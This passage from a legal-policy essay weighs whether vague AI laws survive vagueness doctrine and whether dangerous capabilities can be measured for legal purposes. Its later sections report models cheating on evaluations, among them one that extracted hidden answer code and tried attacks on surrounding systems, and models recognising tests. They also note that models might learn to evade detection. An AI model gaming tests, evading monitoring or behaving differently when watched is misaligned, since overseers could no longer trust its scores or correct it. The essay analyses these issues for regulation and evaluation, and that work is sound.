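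The justices also said they allow more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses plan ahead and can be expected to read the relevant rules or ask an official what they mean. They allow more when the penalty is civil rather than criminal, and a requirement that the defendant acted knowingly can make up for some vagueness. They apply the strictest test to laws that threaten constitutional rights such as free speech. In *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, Rice calls these categories blunt and notes that even the stricter review falls far short of a strong presumption that a law is unconstitutional.

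Courts may apply a strict vagueness test even when a penalty is labeled civil. The village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", so the justices applied a relatively strict test, which the ordinance passed. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a vague clause in immigration law even though deportation is formally civil, and four of the justices in the majority said such a severe consequence called for the strictest test. Judges might reason the same way about a fine of several billion dollars or the loss of a company's right to operate.

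Village officials had disagreed about which items the ordinance covered and had relied heavily on police judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to strike down the ordinance on that ground because the village could still issue more detailed regulations, which often make an uncertain standard clear enough in economic matters. A legislature can therefore pass a broad AI rule for businesses and leave an agency to make it precise.

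### A supermarket manager in Sens

European judges also expect more of professionals. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket in Sens, France, where he sold products such as antiseptics and vitamin C. French pharmacists had a legal monopoly on medicines, which the statute defined broadly to include anything presented as able to cure or prevent disease. A criminal court fined him for selling medicines unlawfully. He complained that the definition was so unclear that French courts had reached different conclusions about the same products.

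In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Article 7. It accepted that many laws are unavoidably somewhat vague, and that a general category may leave doubt about borderline cases. A law can be clear enough even if people need a lawyer to understand it, particularly if they run a business and are used to acting cautiously. France's highest criminal court had consistently taken a strict view of the kind of products Cantoni sold, so a good lawyer would have warned him that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

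Cantoni's lawyer would have had earlier judgments to read, but a lawyer whose client asks whether its model can "disempower" humanity has no precedent to consult. Although the companies that train the most advanced models can afford far better advice than Cantoni could, even an excellent lawyer may have to ask an engineer, who may not know either.

Article 7 would also offer limited protection against the superintelligence offence that ControlAI drafted for Britain, because British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They could read the Act's words narrowly or declare it incompatible with the Convention, but a declaration would leave the Act in force until Parliament changed it.

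### Two guesses about risk

Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty in 2012 to possessing a rifle as a convicted felon. A federal statute required at least 15 years in prison for that crime if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The trial judge counted Johnson's third earlier conviction, for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, as a violent felony and sentenced him to 15 years.

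The Supreme Court struck down the added clause in 2015, in *Johnson v. United States*. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case describes two uncertainties that Justice Antonin Scalia found in the clause. The first was how to estimate a crime's risk. Under the Court's earlier decisions, a sentencing judge could not consider what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun and had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime instead. The second was how much risk was enough, which the judge had to decide by comparison with four listed crimes that vary widely in how dangerous they are.

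SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2015) reports that Scalia illustrated the difficulty by asking how risky an ordinary case of witness tampering is. One offender may offer a bribe and another may threaten to break somebody's legs, and judges could not tell from the clause which is typical. The Court had tried to apply the clause in four earlier cases without finding a test that lower courts could use consistently, and Scalia concluded that judges were left with "guesswork and intuition".

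Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, feared that many other laws that mention risk would now be struck down. Scalia tried to prevent this by explaining that judges may still apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. Lower courts have followed that distinction. Go Syfert's *Nash v. United States*, which tracks later citations of the turpentine case, shows that a federal court in Pennsylvania quoted it in 2023 in a case against the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. An AI law that lets judges examine a particular model's behaviour is therefore less likely to be struck down for vagueness than one that makes them imagine a typical model.

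Scalia also rejected the idea that a law survives as long as it clearly covers some conduct. In *Flipside*, the justices had required a challenger to show that a law was vague in all its applications, and SCOTUSblog expected the Court to have to return to this disagreement. The disagreement matters for a superintelligence ban because almost everyone could agree that the ban covers an extreme case, such as a system that had already seized control of an army. After *Johnson*, that agreement may not save the ban if a developer with a far less extreme model challenges it.

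### Knowing what you sell

Eight days before it decided *Johnson*, the Court left another loosely worded criminal law in force. Chemists can evade a list of banned drugs by altering a molecule slightly, so in 1986 Congress extended the ban to substances with a chemical structure and an effect "substantially similar" to those of certain listed drugs. Stephen McFadden sold stimulants known as bath salts through a video shop in Virginia, in packets marked "not for human consumption". After his conviction he argued that the government had not proved he knew enough about what he was selling.

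In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court held that prosecutors had to prove knowledge, and sent the case back because the trial judge had told the jury otherwise. Prosecutors could show that McFadden knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know which drug it was. They could also show that he knew the features that made it similar to a listed drug, even if he had never heard of the statute. The justices added that this requirement reduced any problem of vagueness, since a seller who knows those facts is much less likely to break the law by accident.

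A legislature could write a similar clause for AI. Suppose a regulator had tested one model and restricted it because it helped novices make a pathogen. The law could then forbid the knowing release of any other model that gave substantially similar help. Prosecutors could use the developer's test reports and staff messages to show that the developer knew. A jury could compare the new model with the restricted one, whereas a ban on "dangerous" models would give it no reference for comparison.

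However, a knowledge requirement gives developers a reason not to test their models. If a company never tests whether its model can help with pathogens, it is hard to prove the company knew that it could. Legislators can require tests, or punish recklessness as well as knowledge. A knowledge requirement also can't make up for a missing definition. Unlike McFadden, who could know what was in his packets, a developer cannot know that its system has a forbidden property if nobody can say what the property is.

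### Bump stocks and the single function of a trigger

Since the 1930s, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an attachment that uses recoil to slide a rifle back and forth against the shooter's finger, so that the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun. In October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill about 60 people and wound hundreds. The federal firearms agency had told manufacturers that such devices were legal. In 2018 it decided that bump stocks were machine guns and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in.

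Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Texas, surrendered two bump stocks and sued. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3. The trigger of a rifle with a bump stock still has to reset before each shot, so the majority held that each shot required a separate function of the trigger. Justice Alito agreed that Congress would probably have seen no important difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock, but thought only Congress could change the text. The dissenters thought "single function of the trigger" referred to the shooter's single pull, after which the gun keeps firing.

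The statute's wording was precise enough that manufacturers could use it to design a product that gave buyers most of what Congress had forbidden. A compute threshold similarly misses a dangerous model trained with computation just under the limit. The firearms agency lost because Congress had not given it power to change the definition, and legislators can avoid that part of the problem by granting that power in advance.

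### Who may finish the definition

Two weeks after *Cargill*, the Court changed how American judges treat an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Since 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had generally accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), owners of herring boats objected to paying for the government observers on board. The statute allowed officials to require observers but was unclear about who should pay for them on those boats. The Court abandoned *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

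The majority in *Loper Bright* recognised that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a statutory term or fill in details. Judges must then check that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

How much weight a court gives an agency's definition depends on the wording of the statute. If Congress bans "dangerous AI systems" without defining the term, a department may publish its opinion that the ban covers any model that completes six of ten test attacks, but a judge who thinks "dangerous" means something else can reject that opinion. If Congress instead bans systems that exceed "capability thresholds that the Secretary shall set by rule", the judge has to start from the Secretary's thresholds. A legislature in the United States can therefore still choose to enforce now and define later, as long as the statute specifies who will write the definition.

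The Constitution also requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has enforced this test very leniently since the 1930s. It applied the test again in 2025 and upheld a telephone and internet subsidy programme. The Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over questions of vast economic and political importance, which would probably include halting the training of most advanced AI. An express instruction to set thresholds would do much to meet that requirement.

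Drug law again provides the closest precedent. In the 1980s Congress allowed the Attorney General to ban a new drug temporarily when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. People could go to prison for making a drug that no legislator had considered. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the arrangement in *Touby v. United States* (1991), because Congress had specified what the Attorney General must consider and had meaningfully limited the power. An AI regulator with a similar power could add a capability to a list of criminally banned capabilities within weeks, but the ban would apply only to conduct after the addition.

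EU law requires the legislature to decide the essential elements of a measure and lets it delegate the rest to the Commission. The Commission can therefore change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission could not use the same power to turn a duty to report into a ban on training.

### Applying the cases to four AI provisions

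Two of the four provisions below are proposals and the other two are new, so this analysis applies older cases and is not settled law. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar looks the most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, at least in the parts that carry prison sentences.

#### The superintelligence ban

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a precursor is a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. A jury would have to imagine how a present system might contribute to a future one, then decide how likely that outcome must be to count as "could." These resemble the two guesses in *Johnson*, and the forecast of a future system resembles the imaginary market that Holmes rejected. Prosecutors would reply that a jury could at least examine a real system, whereas the sentencing judge in *Johnson* was not allowed to consider the defendant's actual conduct. That reply is serious,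 but it answers only part of the objection, because superintelligence would still be hypothetical.

The bill's six named characteristics are easier to defend than the general phrase. A court could limit the offence to them and read each one narrowly. A developer that deliberately built a system to hack into computers would then have little ground for complaint. The words "greatly accelerate" would still be hard to apply, since it is unclear whether a tool that saves researchers two hours a day would qualify.

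The bill punishes recklessness, which helps prosecutors less than the knowledge requirement did under the drug law in *McFadden*. An executive can be reckless about a fact, such as whether a model can copy itself, but it is unclear what it means to be reckless about whether a skill "could lead to" something that has never existed. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds that others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

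The law's failure to restrain officials may be an even greater weakness. If Reason is right that the leading companies' systems already have forbidden characteristics, all of those companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. Prosecutors could then choose which executives to charge, much as the police could choose among drivers on the 5 km/h motorway. This is the strongest argument for the weaker claim that punishment must wait for a definition. But Congress could avoid the problem without defining superintelligence, by punishing only people who train a listed kind of model without a licence.

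#### The European duties and fines

The EU calls the fines in its AI Act administrative, but the European Court of Human Rights considers what a penalty does as well as its label. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), it treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal for the purpose of the right to a fair trial. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would probably count as punishment too. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also contains the legality principle, so a developer could rely on that principle in the EU's courts.

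The main duties should survive such a challenge. European competition law has long prohibited "abuse" of a dominant position, with examples but no complete definition. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google under that prohibition. The AI Act gives developers clearer notice of whether it covers them, because they can count their training operations and the Commission must tell them if it designates a model on other grounds. *Cantoni* also suggests that judges would expect companies of this size to take legal advice.

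A fine for failing to report a "serious incident" would be riskier. The Institute for Law & AI explained that the definition does not clearly cover a break-in that damages no physical property, and that the wider reading comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Guidelines can clarify a term but cannot add a new meaning to it, which is roughly what the American firearms agency tried to do. If a developer ignored the guidelines and did not report a purely digital break-in, the Commission could demand information about it with little legal risk, but a court might overturn a large fine on appeal.

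#### A judge's order to suspend a model

Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of mass harm. Vagueness should be a minor problem, because the order would specify which model to switch off and the company would be punished only if it disobeyed. American courts already issue orders under similarly broad wording. Since 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency has been able to ask a judge to stop the handling of waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment.

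Requiring a judge to decide also restrains officials, because the department must explain its evidence to someone outside it. The Sanders and Casar bill would give that decision to its new department. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Such orders would still give clear notice, but a company would have to go to court afterwards to challenge them.

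The main uncertainty is whether courts will treat a model's code or answers as protected speech. If they do, an order to suspend the model would face a much stricter test. In 1999 a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the government then changed its export rules and the rehearing never took place. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Neither case settles whether the government may switch off a model because of what it can do.

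#### A compute threshold

A limit of 10^25 or 10^26 operations gives better notice than any of the other provisions. The developer of a harmless model might still object that the limit covers the model for no good reason. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in the Flipside case. It observed that if the village had banned every kind of pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could have argued only that the law went too far, not that it was vague. American judges rarely strike down business regulation for going too far, and the Court thought it rational to regulate goods that have both lawful and unlawful uses.

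Disputes would remain about which operations to count. A developer might train a small model on text generated by a much larger one, and argue that the larger model's operations belong to a different training run. A statute or regulation would have to settle this, but it is a question of accounting and engineering that doesn't require a jury to predict a catastrophe.

The Sanders and Casar bill also requires the new department's secretary to adjust its threshold every year, according to The Standard. *Loper Bright* should not prevent this, because the bill expressly grants the power, but the legality principle would limit how the secretary uses it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model with 8 × 10^24 operations in December, and the secretary lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 in January. Prosecutors could not charge the developer for the December training, but they could charge it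 for fine-tuning the model in February if the pause was still in force.

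## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured to a legal standard

A capability threshold gives fair notice only if the developer and the regulator can tell whether a model has crossed it. Existing tests can often show that a model has done something alarming, but they are much worse at showing how often it would do so, how much it would help a criminal, or that it can't do a given task.

### From a phrase in a statute to a verdict

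Suppose a statute bans the release of any model that "gives novices serious help in making a biological weapon". The danger is a deadly attack, and the capability is help that makes such an attack more likely to succeed. Testers can't ask novices to make a weapon, so they must choose a safe laboratory task that resembles making one. The regulator compares the test score, such as the share of novices who finish the task, with a cut-off, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law.

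Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are sound. Legislators may name a capability that has little to do with the danger, or testers may choose a task that leaves out the hardest part of an attack. The score may depend on how the testers equipped the model, or on luck. The cut-off may be arbitrary, and the court may not know how to treat a score close to it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that capability tests do not measure risk directly. Harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well the targets are defended, so a model good at hacking is a greater danger to a hospital with old software than to a bank. The paper adds that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the extra help a model gives an attacker, identifies a real concern but is not quantified well enough to be enforced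 consistently.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public test of whether AI helps novices in a real biology laboratory is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study, run in the summer of 2025, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these people, 77 were assigned at random to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group was given instructions or told which materials to use.

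Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that AI help might have cut the novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62). A developer could still cite the result as evidence that its model is harmless.

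If the law banned models that doubled novices' success rate, this trial could not show whether the models broke it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% at the usual significance level.

The answer also depends on which result the law counts. The group with AI help did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of them grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI help raised success about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had registered the core tasks as their main outcome before the trial began, so the result on those tasks deserves the most weight. A statute would also have to fix the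 outcome in advance, or each side's expert would choose the one they preferred after seeing the results.

Trials like this are also slow. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic alone had released two newer flagship models. A regulator can learn little about those models from the trial.

### Three time horizons for one model

Tests of software skills are faster because nobody has to train in a laboratory, but their scores can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. The test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes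 and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on what the evaluators did with such attempts. Suppose a law banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours:

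| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Apparently legal |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Apparently illegal |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts | Apparently illegal |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do its assigned work. But if the law is about hacking, a model that breaks into the scoring system has arguably demonstrated the forbidden skill. Excluding the cheating attempts, which may seem like a neutral compromise, removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

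The usual rule would not settle the case either, because the interval it gives includes 24 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and instead judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That judgment may well be right, but a developer could not have learned it from a statute beforehand.

A court would also ask how independent the evaluators were. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

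### Two set-ups for GPT-6 Astra

Even an honest model's score depends on the set-up used in the test. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, is an unusually clear example, though it does not test dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% with another set-up, which preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

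The equipment affected Astra's score more than the effort setting, which controls how hard the model is told to think. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second set-up, 34 points above its best standard result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with the previous model.

If the legal limit were 80%, a developer and a regulator could both test Astra honestly and reach opposite verdicts. ARC Prize defends both set-ups because the standard one compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A dangerous-capability law should give more weight to the second result, since a serious attacker would use the best tools available.

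But a statute that names one set-up will become outdated when somebody invents a better one, and if no set-up is named, people may compare figures from different set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. If a model performs worse in a test than it would elsewhere, its score understates the danger, and if it behaves better, the score overstates how far people can trust it. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the road. But an AI developer may not intend or know about the difference,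 and nobody can safely release a dangerous model to check how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Three successes in ten runs

Luck also affects the score, especially when testers run a test only a few times. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute first reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three out of ten runs. In a more recent evaluation, it did so in six out of ten.

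If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and one with a true rate of 65% would have about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap, so luck may explain much of the difference between the evaluations. More runs would narrow the range. Thirty successes in 100 would give an interval of about 21% to 40%.

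Under the imaginary ban described earlier, which covers any model that completes at least six of ten listed attacks, luck would decide many cases. If success in one attack does not affect the others, a model with a 50% chance on each would complete at least six about 38% of the time. A more capable model, with a 70% chance on each, would complete five or fewer about 15% of the time. A developer who could repeat the test until this second model stayed below six would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five tries. The law would therefore need to fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

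Testers need many runs to show that a model rarely succeeds. A model with a 5% success rate has about a 4.8% chance of failing 59 times in a row (0.95^59). The chance of 58 straight failures is just above 5%, so testers need 59 runs without a success to exclude a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If the model succeeds once, they need 93 runs in total. To exclude a rate of 1% or more with the same confidence, they need 299 runs without a success.

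Researchers sometimes claim more than their results support. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for several models that failed all ten runs of the network attack. But a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time.

Even a 5% success rate can matter, because an attacker who can try 100 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. All these calculations apply only to the task and set-up that the testers used.

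### The burden of proof

Suppose the law bans models that succeed at the network attack more than 20% of the time, and a model succeeds in three runs out of ten. If the regulator has to prove with 95% confidence that the model is over the limit, it will lose, because a model with a true rate of 20% would succeed three or more times in about a third of such tests. If the developer instead has to prove with the same confidence that the model is under the limit, the developer will lose on the same evidence.

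Courts don't use 95% confidence as their standard. In most civil cases, a claim has to be more likely true than not. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, three successes in ten attempts would make it about 84% likely that the true rate was above 20%. That might be enough for a civil order to stop releasing the model. It shouldn't be enough to send anyone to prison, because a 16% chance that the rate is 20% or lower is a reasonable doubt.

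AI companies have sometimes taken on the burden of proof themselves. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but because of the doubt it tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls.

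On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might already have seen the test material, the company built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Experts also watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system.

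A law that required the developer to rule out the capability would have applied to Astra by 7 August, while one that required the regulator to prove the capability existed might not have applied until September, if at all. A defence lawyer would ask whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI did not have to win that argument because it was applying its own rule to itself.

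Companies have been similarly cautious about biology. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology without "definitive evidence", and that Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Both companies mainly had to add safeguards and could still release their models. If crossing a threshold meant a ban on sales, a developer would have a strong reason to dispute every uncertain result.

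### A common minimum for all developers

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds that would apply to every leading developer and that outsiders could check. Companies could still set stricter ones. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the proposal starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage each success does.

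For example, if criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, of which $200 million is due to the model. The figure also depends on who can use the model. A version that anyone may download adds more harm than one limited to a few vetted customers, so a capability that is acceptable in the limited version may be unacceptable in the downloadable one.

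#### Cyberattacks

Under the proposed minimum for cyberattacks, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole 32-step network attack with a fixed set-up and a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The limit matters because models succeed more often with more tokens, and researchers have not found a point at which extra tokens stop helping.

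No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten runs, and OpenAI's own threshold prompted it to add new safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but its result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which no longer had a cyber threshold. The more capable model therefore faced the weaker rule, which is good evidence for a common minimum.

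Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of the exact 95% interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger their rule. But a single success would trigger it, because the lower end is above zero after any success at all. Even one success in ten runs gives a range of about 0.25% to 45%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 95% chance in 59, so a developer would prefer to do as few runs as possible. Letting one success trigger the rule may be tolerable for a duty to add safeguards, because one success does prove that the model can complete the attack.

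The estimates of expected harm are much less reliable. They assume that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. The calculation suggests that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion, but Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs by judgment and left out how AI helps defenders. They compare the total with the $1 billion in California's law, while acknowledging that the law counts damage from a single incident and they count damage over a whole year. They don't base the cyber minimum on these dollar figures. In practice, a test result triggers it, and the expected harm is the reason that result matters.

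#### Biological weapons

The same method did not produce a usable minimum for biology. An attacker must complete several stages, from planning to releasing a weapon, and existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers every stage, that other researchers have validated and that leading models have not already mastered. They also have no record of sophisticated modern attacks to check their estimates against, whereas cybercrime provides plenty of data.

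Anthropic's trials show how weak the evidence is. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory plans as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the company's threshold of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both have been due to chance. The newer model may also have detected that it was being tested, which could have affected its results.

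A ratio can mislead as well. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of making a good plan and a 2% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory, or a 1% chance overall. A model that guarantees a good plan doubles the overall chance to 2%, but 98 novices in 100 would still fail. A legislature would have to decide whether to judge the model by the doubling or by the one-percentage-point rise, and estimate how many novices would try.

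#### Automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating the harm from AI that speeds up AI research, because nothing like it has happened before. They propose measuring the speed of progress instead. A developer would cross their threshold if AI made its models improve at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months.

The rule was tested on Mythos Preview using an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 16.4 points a year on this index. Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the trend. Mythos Preview did not cross the rule's threshold, which would have required a score of about 175.

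The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's framework refers to a doubling, which Anterola and colleagues treat as equivalent if it lasts a year. Five times normal speed for three months and twice normal speed for a year both produce one extra year of progress. By the same arithmetic, Mythos Preview represented about seven extra months. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That increase would also fall well short of the proposed rate, though it might satisfy Anthropic's rule if it lasted.

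This threshold is attractive because anyone with the scores and dates can check the calculation. However, it can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more chips. A developer could also avoid crossing it by delaying a release. In addition, the fast progress it detects happened before the new model was available to help with research.

### How precise companies' own thresholds are

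California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the wording of these frameworks now has legal consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

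Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Most companies promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

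The scores measure what a company's document promises rather than what the company does, and they depend on the scorers' judgment. The scorers also work for SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they applied. But even a company that disagreed with that standard would have to admit that the word "severe" does not give a measurement.

The companies don't measure the same things either. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so one model could cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google's. For biology, OpenAI compares a novice using its model with a novice using the tools available in 2021, while Hong and colleagues compared their novices with people using the internet in 2025. A model might look much more helpful against the older baseline.

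Anthropic has openly declined to apply one of its thresholds literally. The threshold covers models that can "significantly help" expert-backed groups create biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than those of the past. In April 2026 the company wrote that many models already gave such help if the words were taken at face value. It did not consider the threshold crossed, because it thought a literal reading missed the risk the policy was about, and it said it would probably revise the wording. This is a sensible way to treat an internal policy, but a company would be in a weaker position if it told a judge that it had not meant its published threshold literally.

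### Why loss of control is still unsettled

There is even less agreement on a threshold for loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, looked for a common definition in AI research and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but found none. Some writers think loss of control requires superintelligence, while others think a sufficiently capable machine is enough. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, which the EU's code of practice doesn't necessarily require. An escape that engineers stopped within a week might therefore count as loss of control under the code but not under the report.

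The bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes much further. Its definition includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes two sentences when its operator asked for one. A court might limit the phrase to behaviour that is harmful to humanity, which the definition mentions at the end, but the bill lists the two as separate items.

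Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control. The mildest covers incidents that are fairly easy to contain. The next covers great damage that people can still stop at a high cost, and the most severe covers permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. They say the boundaries are not exact, so a legislature couldn't use them as they stand. They also don't propose capability thresholds, because researchers still know too little about how capabilities contribute to loss of control.

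A capability score would be a poor guide to danger, which also depends on what a model tends to do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a simulated test with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried such an attack in 56% of tests. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. On this evidence, a ban based on hacking skill might stop Astra, the better-behaved model, and allow GPT-5.6 Sol.

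That evidence is weak, however. The developer ran the test itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 20, a model that cheats 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of them. Another test might also reverse the ranking of the two models.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, because this suggested the company would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could then see the same excellent score from a safe model and a deceptive one. METR thinks outsiders could tell them apart only with deep access to the developer's internal systems.

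Stix and colleagues would start with what is easier to inspect, such as where a company uses an AI system, what tools the system can reach and what it has permission to do. An inspector doesn't need to measure a model's capabilities to check whether it has access to the controls of a power station.

### Courts and uncertain measurements

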